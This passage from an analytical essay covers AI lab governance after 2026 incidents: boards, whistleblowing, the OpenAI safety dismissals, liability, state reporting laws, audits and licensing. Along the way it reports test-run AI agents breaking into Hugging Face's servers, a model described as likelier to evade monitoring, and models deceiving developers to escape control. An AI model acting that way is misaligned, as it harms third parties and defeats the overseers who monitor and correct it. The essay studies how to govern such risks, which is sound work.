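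OpenAI has also made computing power conditional on security. In August, many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold until they met a tougher security standard. This gives researchers who want their computing power back a reason to help with security. The pressure shifts to whoever certifies that a project has met the standard, which is another reason for that person to be independent of research and product managers.

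### Trusts, foundations and boards

Boards make larger decisions, such as whether to release a model, replace a chief executive or accept a year of poor results. They could not have intervened on 27 June, since even the leaders who handled the response in July didn't know what earlier responders had seen.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of the company's board, is meant to keep investors from controlling such decisions. Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 to choose one director at first and eventually a majority. The trust has used this power to appoint directors including Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix. Both are experienced executives but not AI safety specialists. Only the board's minutes would show whether directors chosen by the trust have ever overruled management on safety.

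The original design allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If the founders' 50.1% of the votes counts towards such a majority, outside investors can't weaken the trust unless some founders join them. This protects the trust from impatient shareholders but does little to protect it from founders and large investors who agree with each other.

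Anthropic's stock-market listing makes it easier for shareholders to sue directors over their duty to balance profit against the public interest. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a private public benefit corporation need 2% of its shares to bring such a case. At Anthropic's valuation in the spring, that stake was worth about $19 billion. For a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. A few safety-minded investors could therefore sue, although they would struggle to win because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could approve. Investors who think the company is too cautious could sue on the same terms.

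The listing also lets employees see the value of their shares every day. Investors who cannot replace the board can still sell, and if the price falls, employees lose money too. A director who wants to delay a model for two months may therefore face resistance from employees as well as investors.

OpenAI's structure formally gives safety more priority. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general, directors deciding safety and security questions must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release. At the time of the restructuring, however, nearly all of the Foundation's directors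 also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

OpenAI told Fortune in July that the committee oversaw its review of the Hugging Face incident. The company has not made clear whether the committee ordered any of the pauses that followed. In September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why OpenAI had released Astra after acknowledging that the model would be harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring. The committee could answer by publishing its reasons for allowing the release. If it never considered whether to allow it, its power to halt a release has little practical effect.

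OpenAI's non-profit board has dismissed its chief executive once, in November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Fortune (2024) notes that three directors focused on AI safety then lost their seats. The board had not accused Altman of any particular unsafe decision, so the episode is a poor test of how it would have handled one. But it showed that legal control of a company gives a board little power if the employees side with the person it has dismissed. Many of those employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a high valuation.

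A more modest power, such as letting a committee delay a model for a month, may therefore be more useful. Few employees would resign over such a delay, so a board can use the power more than once.

### Channels for speaking up

A board learns about most problems from management unless staff have another way to reach it. According to a letter from twenty House Democrats, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the models' release on schedule. Constantin notes that the lawmakers took this account from *The New York Times*.

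If the report is accurate, this is the most direct evidence so far that commercial deadlines made OpenAI's testing less safe. But it is second-hand, and the executives' exact words might change how we should interpret it. OpenAI also never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in July. However, GPT‑5.6 Sol was a commercial product and was run in the same tests, which lacked the monitoring that OpenAI already used elsewhere. An on-call engineer who had heard about the executives' answer would have had good reason to think that stopping a run would be unwelcome.

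The two employees apparently reached people with the power to act. A better channel would have let them take the matter to the Safety and Security Committee when the executives refused, and required the executives to answer in writing. The lawmakers say OpenAI left these warnings out when it replied to an earlier letter on 31 August.

In June 2024, current and former employees of frontier labs asked for something like this in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism and to promise not to retaliate. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Senator Schatz's office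 later asked OpenAI whether it followed the strict non-retaliation rules it imposed on its suppliers, and to whom its whistleblowing channels reported. A hotline is of little use if its reports go to the executive whose decision is in dispute.

OpenAI used to tell departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, later described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish work on the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI dropped the terms in May 2024 after they became public. Anthropic admitted that year that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism, and promised not to use such terms in a way that discouraged people from raising safety concerns.

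Dropping these terms protects people who have left. Current employees have more to lose because their shares usually vest over several years. An engineer with $3 million in unvested shares would lose $60,000 if their public warning cut the share price by 2%, but the full $3 million if they were dismissed for giving it. Fear of dismissal is therefore likely to silence more people than concern for the share price.

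A lab could reduce that fear by letting shares keep vesting for anyone it dismisses soon after they make a good-faith safety report, unless an outside arbitrator finds serious misconduct. Some employees who expect to be dismissed might file weak reports to protect their shares, so the arbitrator would need the power to reject such reports. The promise would still be more credible than a general statement that the company welcomes criticism, because breaking it would cost the company money.

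### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation. Wang helped lead the programme that builds the arguments that a model is safe.

OpenAI said the three employees it dismissed had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not disclose the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required "a high degree of trust."

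The researchers describe their dismissals differently. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quotes his reply that "talking to METR" was his job. Wang says she was told it was because she had opened an executive's email. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

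Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller defence in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that the company had given Wang access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and that its IT staff had failed to remove that access when she asked. They say she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by human monitors. According to the letter, he discussed this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. The three also deny leaking information about Astra's design to the press.

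One detail in the House Democrats' letter helps OpenAI's case somewhat. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the break-in. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, so it doesn't show that the researchers shared anything improper. But it would have made it harder for OpenAI to find out whether they had, and a company has a legitimate interest in knowing what its staff tell outsiders about unreleased models and unpatched flaws.

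Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they believed was their job, especially as they say OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. OpenAI may have had real grounds and still have treated three safety researchers more harshly than it would have treated a product team. Records of how it handled similar breaches by product staff would help to settle this. Its explanation would be much more convincing if it had dismissed them, and the researchers' suspicion would look better founded if it had only given them a warning.

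The effect on the remaining staff depends only partly on who is right, because people who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong will avoid anything that resembles it, including useful conversations with evaluators. Over the summer, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the public letter on pacing AI development, but OpenAI had endorsed it, so signing took much less courage than criticising the company would. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without revealing anything about the three cases.

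The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to give METR less access. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that the episode shows labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This claim is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face announced its own break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible. It is more accurate for incidents that stay inside a lab, which only employees and invited evaluators can see.

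### Standards for how labs are organised

So far each lab has chosen its own reforms. Kapoor and Narayanan want standards for organisational governance to be one of the main ways of pacing AI development. They argue that better methods for controlling agents, and tools based on existing ones, will achieve little unless companies are organised to use them.

Such a standard might bar a lab from beginning a larger training run until it has working monitors, a tested way to stop the run and a safety chief who doesn't report to a product head. The lab could then scale up only as fast as it put these in place. Unlike a direct limit on capabilities, this would not require governments or rivals to agree on how to measure progress or how much is too much. It would also have caught several of the failures of 2026, which came from unclear responsibility and missing monitors.

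Brundage explains in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that companies also need a reason to follow a standard, and others need evidence that they do. The American nuclear industry built a system with all three parts after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect how each plant is run and grades it. Chief executives learn each other's grades, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums, so a bad grade hurts an owner's reputation and raises its insurance costs.

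Even this system missed dangerous neglect. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The federal regulator had wanted the plant inspected earlier, but the owner had persuaded it to allow several more weeks of operation. AI labs would be harder to inspect than nuclear plants, because their methods change every few months and no insurer has decades of accident data to set prices with.

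Organisational standards also depend on control keeping pace with ability. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that it can, and think extra money is better spent on controlling agents than on improving their values. Korbak and colleagues are more worried. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who describes the ability to monitor models' written reasoning as "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction." If models stopped reasoning in words people can read, a lab could learn very little from even excellent monitoring procedures. The standard would then have to restrict how labs design models, which is much closer to limiting development itself.

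### How long reforms last

Leaders who adopt any of these reforms can drop them when they become expensive. OpenAI's promise of computing power for its safety team lasted less than a year, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors didn't once that commitment seemed likely to matter. In August, OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework just as its models approached or reached the framework's critical thresholds. Rules written mostly in 2023 probably do need more detail now, but if the new version allows something the old one would have stopped, that will show that the old one could do little to constrain OpenAI.

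Internal rules can nevertheless create duties that outsiders enforce. OpenAI began as a non-profit, which gave the attorneys general of California and Delaware a say in its restructuring. In April 2025 former employees and others urged them to stop OpenAI from ending the non-profit's control. Fortune notes that twelve former employees had also asked a federal judge for permission to weigh in on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The next month, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control. A legal commitment made ten years earlier had helped to stop OpenAI's leaders from changing the structure as they wanted.

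Records can outlast a change of leadership too. If a lab must log every severe alert, along with who decided how to respond and why, a later investigator can find out whether someone ignored a warning to meet a deadline. People also tend to choose their reasons more carefully when they know others may read them. Some will write less down, so the rule needs to treat a missing entry as a failure in itself.

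How much this helps depends on whether anyone outside the company can require access to the records. The twenty House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI cannot force it to answer. Their letter asked 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November, including what the three researchers had shared and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

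## Outside rules that change what caution costs a lab

Unlike the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI, a court can order a lab to hand over its records. A legislature can require labs to keep those records, and it can also pass laws that change whether a lab gains by hurrying.

### Making a hasty lab pay for the harm

In the earlier example of two competing labs, a lab gained 14 by hurrying but exposed outsiders to a 10% chance of losing 300. That is an expected harm of 30, and the lab paid none of it. If the lab had to pay half, it would expect to pay 15, and hurrying would leave it 1 worse off. The break-even share is 14 divided by 30, or about 47%. A lab that expects to pay more than that share does better by being careful, even if its rival hurries.

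The share a lab expects to pay can be much lower than the share it legally owes. Suppose outsiders trace half of all accidents to the lab responsible, win two-thirds of their lawsuits and collect 90% of what the courts award. Multiplying these gives an expected share of 30%. The lab then expects to pay 9 and gains 5 by hurrying, even though it is in principle liable for everything.

Detection was a problem in 2026, when Anthropic took months to find one of its own cases. It can also be hard to prove who caused the harm. If a lab trains the model and a contractor sets up the test, each can blame the other. Courts could make up for undetected accidents by awarding higher damages for the ones that reach them, but US courts mostly reserve such awards for reckless or malicious conduct.

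Bankruptcy also limits the share a lab pays. A lab that can pay outsiders no more than 120 will never pay more than 40% of the 300, so hurrying still gains it 2. This limit matters mainly for catastrophes, because once the damage exceeds everything a company owns, further damage costs it nothing. A company with Anthropic's cash could pay many times over for an accident like the one at Hugging Face. Compulsory insurance would help only up to a point, since Anthropic warns that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

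Even full liability won't deter a lab from hurrying if the prize is large enough. If hurrying gained a lab 35 instead of 14, it would still be 5 better off after paying the full 30 in damages. Liability therefore works better against ordinary carelessness, such as leaving a test unmonitored, than in a contest whose winner expects to dominate the industry.

### Who can sue when an agent breaks in

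*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but experts say US law may not cover agents that act on their own. The main federal anti-hacking statute is a poor fit because it punishes intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's servers. A victim can sue for negligence without proving intent, but many US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which make up much of the cost of a break-in. The victim also has to show that the lab took too little care, and the lab holds most of the evidence.

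Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes lawsuits under existing law as one of the main ways to get redress in the near term, because federal AI legislation is moving slowly. Courts have begun to accept some of these cases. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that one court allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed. The AI LEAD Act, announced in Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), would classify AI systems as products nationwide. That would help people harmed by a product on sale, but it might do little for the victim of a test, because the model may never go on sale.

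Other proposals deal with agents more directly. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A Senate discussion draft would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). Every incident a lab publishes makes the next one more foreseeable, so under such a rule one company's disclosure would raise the standard for the others.

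A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so they would pay however careful they were, and victims would not have to prove fault. Victims could collect the full amount from any frontier developer in the chain, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. This deals with unclear causation, and partly with bankruptcy, because a solvent developer can pay for an insolvent one. But the bill's strict liability covers only catastrophes. The companion product liability bill, also from the Future of Life Institute (2026), applies more broadly and would direct courts to consider a developer's safety protocols and testing when they decide whether a model is defective.

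Legislators could also reward labs with immunity. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes proposals to protect companies from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose more. In the two-lab example, immunity reduces the lab's share of the harm to zero, so the lab again gains 14 by hurrying. This arrangement makes outsiders safer only if the auditors would catch a lab that hurried and the lab would then lose its immunity.

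Europe has a gap as well, because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence from developers and let courts presume causation in some cases. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

### What three states require

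AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting that California, New York and Illinois have passed. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

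New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

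The maximum fine of $1 million is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. That may still be enough to make a company file routine paperwork, which costs little, but it is a weak reason to report something embarrassing just before selling shares. A 0.1% fall from Anthropic's spring valuation would have cost its shareholders nearly a thousand times as much. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of yearly sales if the AI Act's research exclusion doesn't protect it. Even then, a hasty lab with 70 of the market in the example would pay only about 2, against a gain of 14.

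The definition of an incident is a bigger weakness than the fines. Most of California's categories require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers models that deceive their developers to escape control, but only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it exempts some tests. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites it as evidence that lawmakers need to require more information sharing. An early federal draft did not require actual harm, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, but it left out deceptive models.

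A broader legal definition of an incident could have made a difference in July. If it had covered what OpenAI's responders saw on 27 June, a 72-hour reporting deadline would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. To file a report, someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what was happening and explain why the run was continuing, though the report would not have stopped the agents by itself.

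Reporting deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, which can give companies a reason not to look for incidents. A lab that never searched its old transcripts would have had nothing to report and so missed no deadline. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring labs to keep transcripts of risky tests and review them within a set period.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish safety staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate that the developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that the developer has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep whoever uses it informed. But the protection from punishment covers employees whose job is managing the risk of critical incidents, which could exclude an engineer on a product team. It also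 doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so it would give an employee little help in a dispute like Korbak's.

### Incident reports and independent investigations

Satya Thallam attributes the 2026 failures to badly secured test environments and suggests that Congress could set up an incident-reporting regime. If he is right about the cause, other labs could have avoided the same mistakes by hearing about them early. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), an earlier proposal he co-wrote, called for a voluntary national hub to collect reports of AI failures, accidents and security breaches. Because reporting would have been voluntary, a lab that wanted to keep quiet would have told the hub little.

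The timing of an incident also affects whether a reporting rule covers it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes mandatory reporting of incidents after a model's public release. Such a rule would not have covered most of the incidents the labs disclosed in 2026, because they happened during tests.

METR wants a more demanding process for the worst incidents. It asks companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The investigators would interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models themselves. They might also retrain a model without parts of its training data to see whether the misbehaviour disappears. METR had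 documented 44 incidents across four companies by May, so investigators would need to choose which to examine. A full investigation could take months, but METR suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

METR can only ask for this access, whereas the US National Transportation Safety Board can demand documents and testimony after an airline crash. The law bars lawyers from using the board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits, so companies have less reason to treat an investigation as the first stage of a trial. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also draws on aviation, where investigators classify the human and organisational causes of accidents to find patterns across many cases. A similar board for AI could have asked OpenAI's on-call staff why they let the run continue on 27 June. Victims could still seek the original logs and messages in court,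 so protecting the board's reports need not make liability useless.

### Auditors and the companies that pay them

On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the accord that six companies had signed in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by the end of December. By the end of January, each is to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls and to aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), advocacy groups had already objected that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent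 audits.

Even when audits are mandatory, auditors are not independent if each lab chooses and pays its own. There are only a handful of frontier labs, so an auditor who loses one client has few others to turn to. In a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and other economists studied pollution audits of industrial plants. Under the usual system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers instead had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less. AI audits are harder, because no instrument measures a model's tendency to escape, but lawmakers could easily copy the way the auditors were paid.

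### Approval before release

A regulator with the power to refuse approval can act before an accident, and doesn't depend on victims finding out what happened. Congress has been slow to create one. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Three newer or revised proposals have since become the main candidates, and none is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the differences:

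| Proposal | Who tests models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

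The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which is longer than the time since Mythos Preview was announced.

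A licence to release a model would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test. The SAFE AI Act would also require testing before internal use, but testing can itself be dangerous. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would address that danger more directly by requiring developers to test advanced models securely before deployment (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

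Critics of licensing say it favours incumbents. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a company that brings in $100 million. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but an exemption based on revenue would also cover a well-funded lab that trains powerful models and sells nothing. The July version of the FRONTIER Act included such labs by applying basic duties to anyone whose training runs passed a computing threshold. Third Way, a think tank that supports mandatory vetting, also wants the vetting process to promote competition.

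Another objection is that delay hurts defenders. After the announcement of Mythos Preview, Uren (2026) urged the government to watch and learn for a while before adopting strict rules. AEI favoured light-touch coordination that would get such models to the government's own cyber defenders early. These are good arguments against a slow, uniform approval process, because hospitals couldn't use the best model to find flaws in their systems while it was under review. They are weaker against staged approval, in which a regulator would let vetted defenders use a model while it decided about general release, much as Anthropic did with Glasswing.

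Anthropic has its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries would also be grounds for blocking a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A lab that felt trapped by competition would want a strict rule for everyone, so the draft is evidence that Anthropic wanted such a rule less than its September essay implied, although Anthropic may have thought a weaker bill had a better chance of passing.

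### Agreements between competitors

Labs could also restrain themselves together, as Amodei proposed. However, US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a joint slowdown resembles an agreement to withhold better products. In the two-lab example, a pact to be careful would benefit both the labs and outsiders. But customers might have to wait longer for better models, and courts mostly consider how an agreement affects competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court reasoned that Congress would have to make any exception for cases where competition endangers people.

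Courts have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay their introduction, and the companies settled. An agreement between AI labs could similarly slow the safety work that costs them money.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed, and public endorsements of the same essay are weak evidence of an agreement. US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule. The subscribers may also struggle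 to show a loss, since Anthropic's development sped up.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave such guidance in 2014, when they announced that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Labs could use similar guidance to exchange incident reports and warnings about faulty test environments.

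Antitrust guidance would not protect a pact to limit the pace of development, because it doesn't bind courts, and private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. An antitrust exemption would give labs more certainty, but they could use a broad one to divide customers or keep prices high. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor and supervise voluntary agreements between competitors, and it gives companies that keep to them a defence against antitrust claims. A direct rule would be simpler, because labs could obey it without agreeing on anything with each other. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

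### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduced an action plan on 29 April, eight days before the company began its preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. According to TechInformed, the plan has five parts: access to defensive tools, coordination between government and industry, security for frontier models, visibility into how people use them, and consumer protection. OpenAI proposes giving trusted defenders advanced models under tighter controls, instead of restricting the models to a small group of approved organisations. It would also expand its own trusted-access programme to federal, state and local government and to smaller providers of critical infrastructure.

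The access proposals would enlarge the market for OpenAI's cyber products. They could still be good policy, since a small water utility has few security staff and may need the help more than a large bank does. The parts on model security and visibility would cost OpenAI money, but OpenAI wrote the plan for itself and can revise it.

OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework could bind the company more firmly. According to a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint would require assessment of frontier models and impose liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. The institute points out that the assessment will have force only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The blueprint also relies on private assessors, and there aren't yet enough of them. With about five frontier labs to assess, a government team might be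 faster and more independent. The blueprint includes liability only as a single principle. If "severe" means only catastrophes, a lab could still expect to bear almost none of the harm from an accident like the July break-in, so it would still benefit from hurrying.

OpenAI can sell defenders access whether or not Congress acts, but it will bear the costs of assessment and liability only if Congress passes effective rules on them. Its lobbying on the details of those rules will therefore be better evidence of its priorities than the blueprint. However, companies only have to list the bills they discussed in US lobbying reports, not which side they took.
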